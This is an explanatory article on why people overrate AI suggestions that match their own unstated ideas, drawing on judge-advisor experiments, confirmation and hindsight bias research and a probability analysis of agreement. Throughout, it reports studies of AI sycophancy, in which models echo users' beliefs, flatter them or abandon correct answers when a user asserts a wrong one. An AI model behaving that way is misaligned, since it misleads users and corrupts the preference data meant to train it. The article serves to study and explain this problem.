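# Why people overrate AI suggestions that match their own unstated ideas

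## What does it mean to overrate a suggestion that matches your own idea?

People often ask an AI chatbot a question when they already have an answer partly in mind. If the reply contains that answer, they may judge it truer, more useful or cleverer than the evidence supports. This overrating is closely related to effects that psychologists have studied for decades, such as confirmation bias and hindsight bias. It differs because the user never told the chatbot what she was thinking, so the AI seems to have reached the idea independently.

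Suppose a researcher gets a surprising experimental result. She suspects that her data are contaminated, say because material from one group of samples got into another, but she has told nobody. She describes the experiment to a chatbot and asks what could explain the result. The chatbot lists five explanations: a real effect, chance in a small sample, contamination, a mistake in the analysis code, and a difference between the groups that nobody measured. She reads the third, recognises her own suspicion, and calls the answer insightful.

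Her suspicion is an unstated idea, meaning a belief, guess or half-formed thought that she had before reading the answer and left out of her prompt. The third item on the list is a matched suggestion, one that the user takes to be the same as her own idea. She can be wrong about the match.

### What "insightful" might refer to

She may mean that the suggestion is true and her data are contaminated, that it contributed something to her work, or that the AI is good at this sort of diagnosis. She overrates the suggestion if she rates any of these higher than the evidence supports. The match is much more relevant to some of these judgments than to others.

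The match can be some evidence that the idea is true. If the AI suggested contamination without a hint from her, two judgments now agree. How much that should move her depends on how often the AI would have listed contamination for clean data, which is probably quite often when a laboratory result is surprising. Listing contamination among five explanations also asserts only that it is possible, which she already knew.

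Much the same is true of the AI's ability. A system that reaches her suspicion from a bare description has probably shown some skill if the suspicion took years in the field to form, but if contamination is on the checklist in any laboratory handbook, the system has shown that it can reproduce the checklist.

A suggestion's contribution is what it added beyond what she would have thought or done without it, which here is close to nothing. She would still have gone back to the samples if the third item had not been on the list. Seeing the suspicion in writing may prompt her to check this week instead of next month, which has some value but doesn't add to her understanding. If she learned anything from the answer, it was more likely from the other four items, such as the analysis code, which she may never have thought of.

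Those four are also the items she is likely to skim. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, usually without noticing. He adds that people do this even when they have no personal stake in a hypothesis. He also quotes Francis Bacon, who complained in 1620 that believers in omens "mark the events where they are fulfilled" and pass over the failures. The researcher could likewise notice the one suggestion that matches her idea and pass over the four that don't.

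These judgments can also reinforce one another. Suppose she decides that the AI is capable because its suggestion matched her suspicion, and then trusts her suspicion more because a capable AI suggested the same thing. She has used the same match as evidence twice. A suggestion can also be overrated even if it is true. If tests later prove the contamination, the suggestion was correct, but that doesn't increase what it contributed.

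People seem able to keep some of these judgments apart when asked for each one separately. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scientists scored AI-generated hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. They rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more likely to be true and less novel, but were still more willing to pursue them. A single overall rating would have hidden that the scientists, at least in their scores, did not mistake familiar ideas for new ones.

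A thumbs-up button records only an overall verdict, which can later be used to train AI models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference data, which are records of which AI answer people chose or how they rated it, and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. If the researcher's thumbs-up enters the preference data, nobody using the data can tell whether she gave it because the suggestion was true, because it added something useful, or because she enjoyed being agreed with.

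### Four ways a match can arise

When an AI's suggestion matches a user's own idea, the match looks the same to her however it came about, but its origin determines which mistake she is most likely to make.

The most favourable possibility is an independent match, which the AI reaches without cues about her idea. She described the experiment neutrally, and the chatbot still suggested contamination. People usually have this situation in mind when they are impressed, as many were when Google's Co-Scientist system proposed a hypothesis that a team of microbiologists had already reached in unpublished work. An independent match is evidence that the idea is true, but it is weaker evidence than it feels if she and the model both learned from the same textbooks and so tend to produce the same explanations. She can also overrate the AI's contribution by crediting it with giving her an idea she already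 had.

Now suppose that her prompt ended with "could anything have gone wrong with the samples?", or that she attached lab notes in which a colleague worried about a dirty freezer. Then she has a cued match, meaning that the prompt, files, stored memory or earlier conversation pointed the AI towards her idea even though she never stated it. Even weak cues can matter. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) added remarks to factual questions in which the user named a wrong answer but said they were really not sure of it. This lowered the accuracy of AI assistants of the time by up to 27%. Wording matters too. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Shaikh and colleagues, who found more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions, and still more when the wording was in the first person.

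Cues other than the user's opinion on the topic can also sway a model. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with a profile of the user placed directly before the user's message. The rate at which the models endorsed claims that called for correction rose by about 7 percentage points. It also rose when the models first read a conversation that belonged to a different persona.

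A cued match can be accurate, helpful and free of flattery without being a second opinion. It is therefore not always a case of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user where the facts do not warrant it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that agreeing with a valid claim is not a failure. If the samples really are contaminated, a chatbot that picks up the worry from the lab notes and lists it has done its job. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to the user as one instance of models' general tendency to shift towards a claim in their context, whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's belief.

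Overrating a suggestion that matches your own idea means treating it as independent evidence when the AI is repeating your idea back to you, which makes you too confident in both the idea and the AI's ability. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that this can mislead even a person who reasons flawlessly, without confirmation bias, if she assumes that the AI draws its examples from the world when it is drawing them from her own guess. They tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the triple 2-4-6, typed a guess at the hidden rule, and got further triples from a chatbot. The rule was that all the numbers are even. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might receive 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule and so doesn't help her tell which is right. Only 5.9% of participants found the rule with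 an ordinary chatbot, compared with 29.5% of those who got random even triples chosen without regard to their guess. Participants stated their hypotheses outright, so the experiment shows the effect a strong cue can have, but not whether a stray hint in a file has as much effect.

A suggestion can also seem to match because it is vague. If the third item instead read "there may be a problem with how the samples were handled", the researcher would take it to mean contamination, while someone who suspected swapped labels or a failed freezer would take it to mean that. Psychologists call a similar pattern in personality readings the Barnum effect, the tendency to rate general statements as accurate descriptions of oneself in particular. For example, "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" fits nearly everybody, but many people think it describes them specifically. *The Power of Perception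 in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies the effect to chatbots and warns that users may mistake AI output for unique insight even when it lacks substance.

In Nickerson's account of diagnostic evidence, an observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. A remark about sample handling may give her some reason to suspect the samples more than the code. But it is about equally probable whether the cause is contamination, swapped labels or the freezer, so it gives her no reason to prefer contamination to the other two. Because the remark loosely matches her idea, she takes it as support for that specific idea, although it covers a dozen, and credits the AI with a precision that she supplied herself.

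Finally, she may never have had the idea. Perhaps she felt a vague unease about the experiment, read the word "contamination", and from then on remembered having suspected it. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an answer, to overestimate how far one knew it beforehand. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish misremembering what one said ("I said it would happen") from overestimating what one could have foreseen ("I knew it would happen"). They explain the bias partly by the way new information strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the others inactive. She therefore recalls her unease about the samples but not her equally real unease about the code.

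Memory for where an idea came from is also unreliable. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people produce ideas with and without a chatbot and asked them a week later which were which. People were worse at telling when AI had been involved, and they overestimated their accuracy. Forgetting an idea's source after a week is different from believing, while reading a suggestion, that one had the idea first, but it makes it more plausible that people form that belief.

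When she wrongly remembers having had the idea before the AI suggested it, she gives the AI too little credit for the idea, rather than too much. She is also too confident that the suggestion is true, because she counts her own opinion and the AI's as two votes for contamination, when there was only the AI's.

These origins can combine. A cue in the lab notes may prompt the AI to make a general remark, which she then remembers as a precise statement of what she had always thought.

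### What the experiments record

Very few studies look at ideas that people kept to themselves, because most record the person's answer first. In a judge-advisor task, the standard design, a person gives an answer, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, ran one with 81 people. Participants chose among three diagnoses for short medical cases, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and then received a recommendation they believed came from an AI. Whether it agreed with them was random, so agreement carried no information about the right diagnosis. Confidence still rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. Because participants didn't know that agreement was random, some rise was reasonable from their side. But the experiment shows how easily a match can produce unwarranted certainty,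 which the literature calls false confirmation when the person and the AI are both wrong.

Professionals respond similarly. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these agreed with their own judgments. *‘Just like I thought’* reports that police officers followed AI recommendations that confirmed their existing views, and that adding explanations did not affect their trust.

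In other studies, such as the number puzzle, the user states an opinion that the AI can see, so researchers measure both how readily the model agrees and how the person reacts to agreement. Research on preference data has a related limit. When Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, they counted only beliefs the user had expressed, explicitly or implicitly, in the conversation. They could not count a suspicion that left no trace in the text.

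The survey by Bao and colleagues comes nearest to the researcher's situation. They withheld the scientists' hypotheses from the models and screened the prompts for wording that would reveal them, so the prompts cued few of the matches. But these were finished hypotheses from posted papers rather than half-formed suspicions. Software measured the resemblance by comparing texts, and nobody asked the scientists whether a suggestion felt like their own.

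The gap exists because an experimenter can show that an idea came before the AI's answer only by having the person record it, and recording the idea changes it. Nickerson notes that people who weighed evidence fairly before taking a position can become quite partial afterwards. Experiments that record answers first may therefore exaggerate the effect for someone who only half-believed her idea. They may also understate it, because recording an idea prevents people from adjusting it to fit whatever the AI offers. The conclusions about unstated ideas are thus partly inferred from related cases, and the true effect could be larger or smaller than those experiments report.

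## Do people rate advice higher when it agrees with them?

They usually do. When researchers record people's answers and then show them advice, people tend to trust the advisor more and feel surer of themselves if the advice matches their answer. This preference for agreement weakens when people can find out who was right. There is also some evidence that people like to consult advisors who disagree with them.

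"Rating advice higher" can mean several things. A person accepts advice if her final answer follows it. She trusts an advisor if she expects its advice to be right, which may show in her ratings or in whether she chooses to hear from it again. She finds advice insightful if she thinks it told her something she would have struggled to work out alone. A person can accept a correct weather forecast and trust the forecaster without finding either insightful. The experiments below measured acceptance, trust or people's confidence in their own answers. None asked directly about insight, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

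### How the judge-advisor task works

Psychologists call the person who makes the decision the judge. In one version of the task, used in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung), the judge reads that Roger Bannister ran the first four-minute mile and places a marker on a timeline to show when she thinks it happened. She can pick a narrow marker if she is sure or a wide one if she isn't. An advisor's marker then appears on the same timeline, and she places a final marker with her first one still in view. In some experiments she then learns the right year, 1954.

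Researchers often measure the effect of the advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone first answers 1960, the advisor says 1950, and she settles on 1957. She has moved three of a possible ten years toward the advice, so the weight she gave it is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it.

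People typically give advice less weight than their own opinion, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) named egocentric discounting. According to Jaquiery and Yeung's review, people discount advice more when they are confident in their own answer, and less when the advisor sounds confident or is an expert. Yaniv also found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their first answer. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) attributes this to an egocentric bias, in which people rely so heavily on their own opinions that they sharply discount anything far from them. A related explanation is naive realism, the belief that one sees the world objectively and that people who disagree must be uninformed or biased. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) cites it as a reason people ignore advisors who disagree with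 them.

The ratio can't show whether people give the most weight to advice that exactly matches their first answer, because the formula then divides by zero. Advice close to the first answer is also a problem, because the ratio can rise well above 1. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) had people answer on a slider that recorded both their choice and how sure they were. Someone who starts 60% sure, sees advice giving the same answer with 70% confidence, and ends up 85% sure, more confident than the advice, has a weight of 2.5. Researchers usually cap the ratio at 1, which would hide this, so Vodrahalli and colleagues allowed values up to 5.

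Counting how often people end up with the advised answer doesn't show how agreement affects them, because a judge who ignores her advisor completely will still "accept" every piece of advice that matches her first answer. To measure the effect, researchers have to look at her confidence, her opinion of the advisor, or how she treats the same advisor later, when it disagrees with her.

### Choosing an advisor

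Jaquiery and Yeung measured trust by letting people choose their advisor. They ran nine experiments and analysed data from 360 people, each of whom took part in only one experiment. Participants first answered questions with the help of two advisors, one after the other. Then, on each new question, they gave an initial answer and chose which advisor to hear from. The advisors were computer programs, so the researchers could set how often each was right and how often it agreed with the participant's initial answer.

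In three of the experiments, participants saw two boxes for 0.3 seconds and judged which contained more dots. In the other six, they dated historical events. Half of the dates experiments included feedback, so participants learned the right answer after each question while getting to know the advisors. The table gives the average choice rates. An asterisk marks those that differ reliably from 50%, the rate expected if people had no overall preference.

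| Share of choices going to… | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| the more accurate advisor over the less accurate | 57%* | 45% | 67%* |
| the more agreeing advisor over the less agreeing | 61%* | 63%* | 52% |
| the agreeing advisor over the accurate one | 46% | 51% | 17%* |

The dots task provides the clearest evidence that people prefer advisors who agree with them. Both advisors were right 71% of the time, but one agreed with participants 77% of the time and the other 52%. In 61% of cases, participants chose the advisor that agreed more often. In the dates task, the agreeing advisor was slightly less accurate and less helpful. Participants' accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after its advice and by 9 after the other advisor's. Participants who got no feedback still preferred the agreeing advisor, by 63% to 37%.

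With feedback, that preference fell from 63% to 52%, which is almost no preference, but individuals varied so much that the drop could be chance. The evidence that feedback has an effect is much stronger when advisors differed in accuracy. Without feedback, people estimating when events happened could not tell a good advisor from a poor one. With it, they chose the good one two-thirds of the time.

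Participants who got no feedback were, on average, indifferent between an advisor that nearly always agreed with them and one that was nearly always right (bottom row of the table). Some always chose the agreeing advisor, and others always chose the accurate one. This is surprising because Jaquiery and Yeung had assumed that people without feedback use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy. If they used nothing else, they should have preferred the agreeing advisor. One explanation the researchers offer is that agreement made some participants suspicious when they knew they had only been guessing. In the dates task, advice from the accurate advisor brought participants almost ten years closer to the right answer on average, and advice from the agreeing one about a year and a half. People who got feedback saw this and chose the agreeing advisor only 17% of the time.

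These experiments followed earlier work by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), who studied how far advice sways people instead of which advisor they pick. People came to trust advisors who often agreed with them, and then followed those advisors more. According to Jaquiery and Yeung's summary, the effect was strongest without feedback but persisted with it. According to Lu and Yin's account of the same work, people trusted an advisor more if it agreed with them mainly on questions where they already felt sure of the answer. Trusting an advisor who agrees is partly reasonable, since two people who judge independently and well will tend to agree. But an advisor can gain the most trust by agreeing with people on the questions where they least need advice.

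### Judging an AI model by its agreement

Lu and Yin tested whether people judge AI models in the same way. They asked 301 people to predict the outcome of real speed dates. Participants read 22 facts about a speed dater and the date, such as how attractive one had found the other, and predicted whether the dater wanted to meet again. They then saw an AI model's prediction and whether it agreed with theirs, gave a final answer, and were never told who was right.

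People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases and had mostly given the same answer to each. Lu and Yin scripted three versions of the model, which matched that majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases. All three were right on 14 of the 20. The version that matched every majority answer repeated all six of the majority's mistakes. The version that matched the fewest got those six right, but got six others wrong that most people had answered correctly. That version is arguably more useful to a person who wants a second opinion, because it can correct some of her mistakes.

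Participants preferred the model that shared their mistakes. They then worked through ten harder cases, where every version of the model made the same predictions. When the model's prediction differed from their own, people who had seen it agree with the majority every time were more likely to switch to its answer than people who had seen it agree least. The difference was about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.49). This measure leaves out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, so people who simply kept their own answer aren't counted as relying on the model. People who had seen more agreement relied on the model more even when it was wrong.

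Participants who had experienced more agreement with the model rated it as more accurate, more competent, more reliable and easier to understand, although it was right equally often in every group. They had no way of knowing that, so the experiment shows only that agreement was enough to raise their opinion of the model, not that they reasoned badly. To rate competence, they judged whether the model's recommendations were as good as those of a highly competent person. This is the closest any question in these experiments comes to insight, but a person could answer yes without having learned anything from the model.

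In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin varied both the model's agreement with participants and its accuracy on the first 20 cases. Before the harder cases, they told participants the accuracy, which was either 50% or 80%. Reliance then depended mostly on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. Chatbot users rarely get such a figure for the kind of question they are asking. Some can check the answer later, as the researcher who suspects contaminated samples might within weeks, but somebody who asks why a friend has gone quiet may never find out whether the chatbot was right.

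A third experiment varied how confident people were in the cases where they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on a case they felt sure about made people rely on it less if most of their agreements with it had also been on cases they felt sure about. It made no difference if most of those agreements had been on cases they were unsure about.

None of this seems to depend much on the advisor being an AI. In a series of experiments, Vodrahalli and colleagues asked more than 1,100 people from a crowdsourcing platform to judge, for example, which period a painting came from or whether an online comment was sarcastic. Everyone got the same advice, the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, but some believed it came from an AI and others that it came from people. The supposed source affected whether people used the advice at all. They changed their answers more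 often for an AI when judging paintings, incomes and photographs of cities, and more often for humans when judging sarcasm, which matched their beliefs about who would be better at each task. Once they decided to use the advice, they used it in much the same way whatever its supposed source.

In these experiments, three features of a question consistently affected how a person responded to advice: whether the advice agreed with her first answer, how confident she was, and how confident the advice was. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues report that advice led to larger increases in people's certainty when it agreed with them. The experiments measured acceptance and certainty, not trust in the advisor.

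### What agreement does to confidence

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues examined this increase in an experiment that collected confidence ratings and had an AI voice randomly confirm or contradict people's diagnoses. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials after a contradiction, compared with 1.2% after a confirmation. They took about 4.7 seconds to give a final answer after a contradiction and 2.6 seconds after a confirmation. A warm, human-sounding voice had no more influence than a flat, machine-like one, although participants rated the warm voice as more trustworthy.

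The difference in changed diagnoses is little evidence either way about a preference for agreement, because someone who always defers to the AI will change her answer only when it contradicts her. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept this and base their argument on confidence, which rose much more after agreement than it fell after disagreement. They argue that simple deference would move confidence by similar amounts in both directions.

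That argument is weaker than it looks, because the average after disagreement combines two groups of trials in which confidence moved in opposite directions. In 176 trials, people kept their diagnosis and their confidence in it fell by 0.36 points. In the other 148, they switched to the AI's diagnosis and were 0.24 points more confident in it than they had been in their own. The fairest comparison is probably between the rise of 0.96 after agreement and the fall of 0.36 when people kept their diagnosis. Even this understates the effect of disagreement, since the people who came to doubt their diagnosis most had presumably switched.

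Some asymmetry probably remains. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people could adjust a bet on their own judgment after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised the bets more than disagreement lowered them. People also considered how strongly the partner held an opinion only when it confirmed their own. In studies with numerical estimates, advice increased confidence most when it was close to a person's own estimate, and the effect shrank to nothing as the advice got further away. Agreement can therefore make people much more confident without changing their answers.

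The shorter decision times also fit this. People have less to decide when an AI confirms their view, so a quick answer isn't a mistake in itself, but it means they spend the least time on the advice most likely to repeat their own errors.

### Professionals and repeated errors

Expertise doesn't remove the preference. Bashkirova and Krpan's triage study measured both trust and acceptance, and found the preference among mental-health professionals and students who had diagnosed a written case before seeing a mock AI's recommendation. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) add in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that participants who considered themselves more expert were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own opinion. They also cite a study in which teachers were reluctant to accept an AI's advice when it contradicted their beliefs about their students.

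Professionals often have good reason to trust their own judgment over a machine's, so these preferences may be harmless when the professional is right. Rosbach and colleagues studied what happens when the professional and the AI are wrong in the same way. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a routine but hard task on which pathologists often disagree. The experts first worked alone and then, two weeks later, repeated the estimates with the help of a real AI model that was accurate on about half of the images.

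The analysis focused on estimates that were more than five percentage points off. When the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction, the expert's final estimate was closer to the AI's figure if their original estimate had been close to it too. An initial gap of ten points left a final gap of about six (a slope of 0.61). This doesn't necessarily mean that experts gave more weight to AI figures near their own, because an expert who always moved four-tenths of the way towards the AI's figure would leave the same gap.

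Rosbach and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second analysis, which estimated how much the final answer depended on the expert's first estimate and on the AI's. When the two estimates were more than 15 points apart, the expert's had a weight of 0.47 and the AI's had 0.43. When they were closer and wrong in the same direction, the weights were 0.25 and 0.60. The experts appeared to rely on the AI most when it shared their error. They were also more confident in these cases, at 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

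These results are suggestive at best. The first group had only 78 estimates and the second only 139. It is also hard to tell statistically which of two close figures a person followed. And an image on which the expert and the AI nearly agree may look clearer, which would raise the expert's confidence even without the AI's suggestion.

The two-week gap makes the study unusually relevant to unstated ideas. In most judge-advisor tasks, people have just committed to an answer and can often still see it on the screen. These experts had recorded their estimates two weeks earlier, and many had probably forgotten the exact figures. When they saw the AI's number, they could compare it with an impression they had not put into words that day. The drawback is that their view of an image may have changed during the gap for reasons unrelated to the AI.

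Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen the effect of agreement, but the slope fell from 0.65 to 0.56, which they interpret as a weaker confirmation bias. However, the experts also relied more on the AI overall when they were short of time, which alone would flatten the slope. The result is therefore weak evidence that hurried experts are less influenced by agreement.

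The term "false confirmation" comes from Rosenbacke's research on doctors who work with AI, and describes cases where the AI agrees with a doctor's wrong diagnosis. Rosenbacke (2025) distinguishes this from two other mistakes, in which a doctor who is wrong rejects correct advice or a doctor who is right accepts incorrect advice. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study of recurring ear infections in which physicians almost never revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. Most of these physicians would presumably have made the same mistake without AI, but its agreement may have reduced their chance of catching it, because a doctor who thinks she has had a second opinion is less likely to look for one.

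### When people choose the advisor that disagrees

All of these experiments had a right answer, or at least participants had reason to think so. People also ask chatbots about choices that depend on their values, and there they may want something other than confirmation. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues found some evidence of this in a study of 121 people (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, November 2026).

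Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. Three AI advisors responded to each dilemma. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the first advisor recommended the party because going would show care for the friend. The second also recommended the party, but because it would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

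They most often chose the third advisor, which shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. It was chosen in 40% of cases, compared with 31% for the first and 29% for the second. Park and colleagues suggest that people look to advice for alternatives as well as confirmation, which makes sense if they care about what an advisor adds.

However, some participants who chose the third advisor may have already agreed with it. The researchers never asked participants what they would do, but inferred it from the questionnaire. Someone who cares more about friendship than achievement may still prefer to stay home the night before a presentation, and only the third advisor recommended that. The other two split the votes of everyone who favoured the party, and together they received 60% of the choices.

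It is also unclear whether shared values attracted people to the third advisor. No advisor recommended staying home for the sake of achievement, so there was nothing to compare the third advisor with. The two advisors that recommended the party could be compared, and people did not reliably prefer the one that shared their values.

The study measured which advisor people would like to consult, which is a form of trust, but not whether they accepted the advice or found it insightful. Its results weigh against the idea that people always want an advisor to endorse their decision. The preference also depended on the advisor's role. Participants next chose an advisor for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what it would say. They could consult it or let it act for them, and in a separate set of tasks they could let it draft a message to a friend.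 The balance between the third advisor and the first, which matched them on both decision and values, shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the first. This eliminated the third advisor's lead, but no advisor had a reliable lead afterwards.

Hearing an unexpected recommendation carries little risk, because the person can always ignore it. It could be riskier to let the AI act on it, which may be why the third advisor became less appealing. The study can't confirm this, because the tasks and the information available changed at the same time. But participants were more cautious about handing over control. They refused all three advisors in 12% of cases when the AI would only be consulted, 27% when it would write a draft and 38% when it would act on their behalf. Those with the strongest values were the most likely to refuse a consultation or a draft, even though one of the advisors had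 been built to share those values and reach the matching decision.

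## When is agreement good evidence that the AI is right?

Agreement is good evidence when the AI is usually right about questions of that kind and reached its answer independently of the user's view. The more likely it is that the AI picked up her view, the weaker the evidence. If the AI would have agreed with her whatever she thought, its agreement is not evidence that it is right.

People who trust an AI more when it agrees with them aren't necessarily making a mistake, but working out how much its agreement should count takes some arithmetic.

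### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose the researcher asks whether her samples are contaminated, and privately leans towards yes. On yes-or-no questions like this, she is right 70% of the time and the chatbot 80%. If their errors are independent, then over 100 such questions the chatbot will agree with her on 56 of the 70 she gets right and 6 of the 30 she gets wrong. She is therefore right in 56 of the 62 cases where they agree, or 90%, so the chatbot's agreement justifies raising her confidence from 70% to 90%.

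An AI might also echo her, meaning that it gives her own answer back whatever the facts are. Let p be the chance that she is right, a the AI's accuracy when it answers for itself, and e the chance that it echoes her. If she is right, the AI agrees either because it echoes her (e) or because it doesn't and gets the question right by itself, which has probability (1 − e)a. If she is wrong, it agrees either because it echoes her or because it makes her mistake independently, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − a). Dividing the ways of agreeing when she is right by all the ways of agreeing gives:

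P(right given agreement) = p[e + (1 − e)a] ÷ {p[e + (1 − e)a] + (1 − p)[e + (1 − e)(1 − a)]}

The table shows the results for p = 0.7 and a = 0.8.

| Chance that the AI echoes her (e) | How often it agrees | Chance she is right if it agrees | Chance she is right if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.70 | (never disagrees) |

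Overrating a matched suggestion means acting as if e were zero. If the AI echoes her half the time and she ends up 90% sure because she ignores this, she is 12 points too confident, even if her reasoning is otherwise right.

The last column stays the same because an AI that is echoing never disagrees, so she knows that any disagreement reflects the AI's own judgment. Disagreement should therefore change her confidence more than agreement does, and the difference grows as e rises. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found roughly the opposite in their diagnosis experiment, where confidence rose much more after agreement than it fell after contradiction.

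Estimates of e vary widely. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports how often recent models dropped their own answer to a multiple-choice question when the user asserted a different one. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. If both were 80% accurate, agreement from Opus should leave the researcher 84% sure and agreement from Sonnet 73%. Everyday rates may be lower. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's finding that 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance included sycophantic behaviour. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. These figures are only a rough guide to e, because an automated classifier judged whole conversations.

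If the idea left no trace in anything the AI could read, e is zero. The user still can't be sure of 90%, because she and the AI may make the same mistakes. Suppose they learned from the same textbooks. Out of 100 questions, she is still right on 70 and the AI on 80, but they are both right on 63 and both wrong on 13. They therefore agree on 76 questions, and she is right on only 83% of those.

When a question has many possible answers, agreement is stronger evidence if people's mistakes are spread across the wrong ones. With ten equally tempting wrong answers, two independent judges would rarely pick the same one, so agreement would leave her about 99% sure. But wrong answers are seldom equally tempting, and if everyone who gets the question wrong picks the same answer, she is back to 90% at best.

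### One match in a list of ten

All this assumes that the AI gives a single answer. Chatbots often give lists, and a longer list is more likely to include the user's idea. If each suggestion has a 10% chance of matching it, the chance of at least one match is 41% with five suggestions and 65% with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

These figures treat the suggestions as independent, which is only roughly true. Items on a list rarely repeat one another, which makes a match more likely. But if the user's idea is unusual, the entire list may miss it. She may also have more than one idea. If she has three separate ideas, each with a 10% chance of matching any given suggestion, ten suggestions would include at least one match about 96% of the time.

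A match on a list may justify very little extra confidence. If a chatbot lists contamination as a possible cause for 95% of contaminated experiments and 80% of clean ones, a researcher who was 70% sure that her experiment was contaminated should be about 73% sure after seeing contamination on the list. The answer might have been more informative if the chatbot had ranked contamination first or given it a probability.

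A match gives her no new option, since she could already have tested the samples, but the extra confidence is useful if it changes her decision. Suppose repeating the experiment with fresh samples would take a month and is worthwhile only if she is at least 75% sure of contamination. At 73%, she should look for quicker tests first. If she treats the AI's list as independent evidence and feels 90% sure, she may spend a month on the wrong problem.

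### Where the cues come from

A user's wording can lead the AI to an idea she hasn't stated. The AI may only mention the idea or may also endorse it, and wording affects mention and endorsement differently.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements with the same content. They gave both versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two AI graders score the answers for sycophancy, which included flattery and excessive agreement. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements produced more of it the more certain they sounded.

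A neutral question is therefore a fairly safe way to get an honest verdict on an idea, but it can't show whether the chatbot would have thought of the idea on its own. If the researcher asks "could contamination explain this?", the chatbot is bound to discuss contamination. She learns something if it says contamination is likely, but nothing from the fact that it mentions contamination.

People with half-formed ideas often write tentatively, which also seems to make models more likely to agree. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked each model about both options, so a model that always preferred the same one would say yes half the time. When users asked neutrally whether Luna was the better choice, models said yes 48% of the time on average. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?"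 raised this to 68%, so models were often endorsing both names. "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered it to 41%, mostly because many newer models were less likely to agree with that wording.

The same models agreed more often when asked other leading questions, so that resistance did not extend to all leading questions. Writing "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. Part of the effect of "maybe" may come from its meaning, since a model can reasonably accept that either name might be better. Parikh checked this with a version that asked only whether to go with Luna, and "maybe" still drew about 21 points more agreement than "right". These decisions had no correct answer, so the results may not apply to questions of fact.

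Dubois and colleagues found that the AI agrees more when the user sounds more certain, while Parikh found that a tentative tag produces more agreement than a confident one. The studies used different wordings, and no simple rule covers both results, so a user can't tell from her own tone how much she has influenced the answer.

Older models were often easier to sway. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions accompanied by a user's statement that they believed a wrong answer. The models picked that answer 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference.

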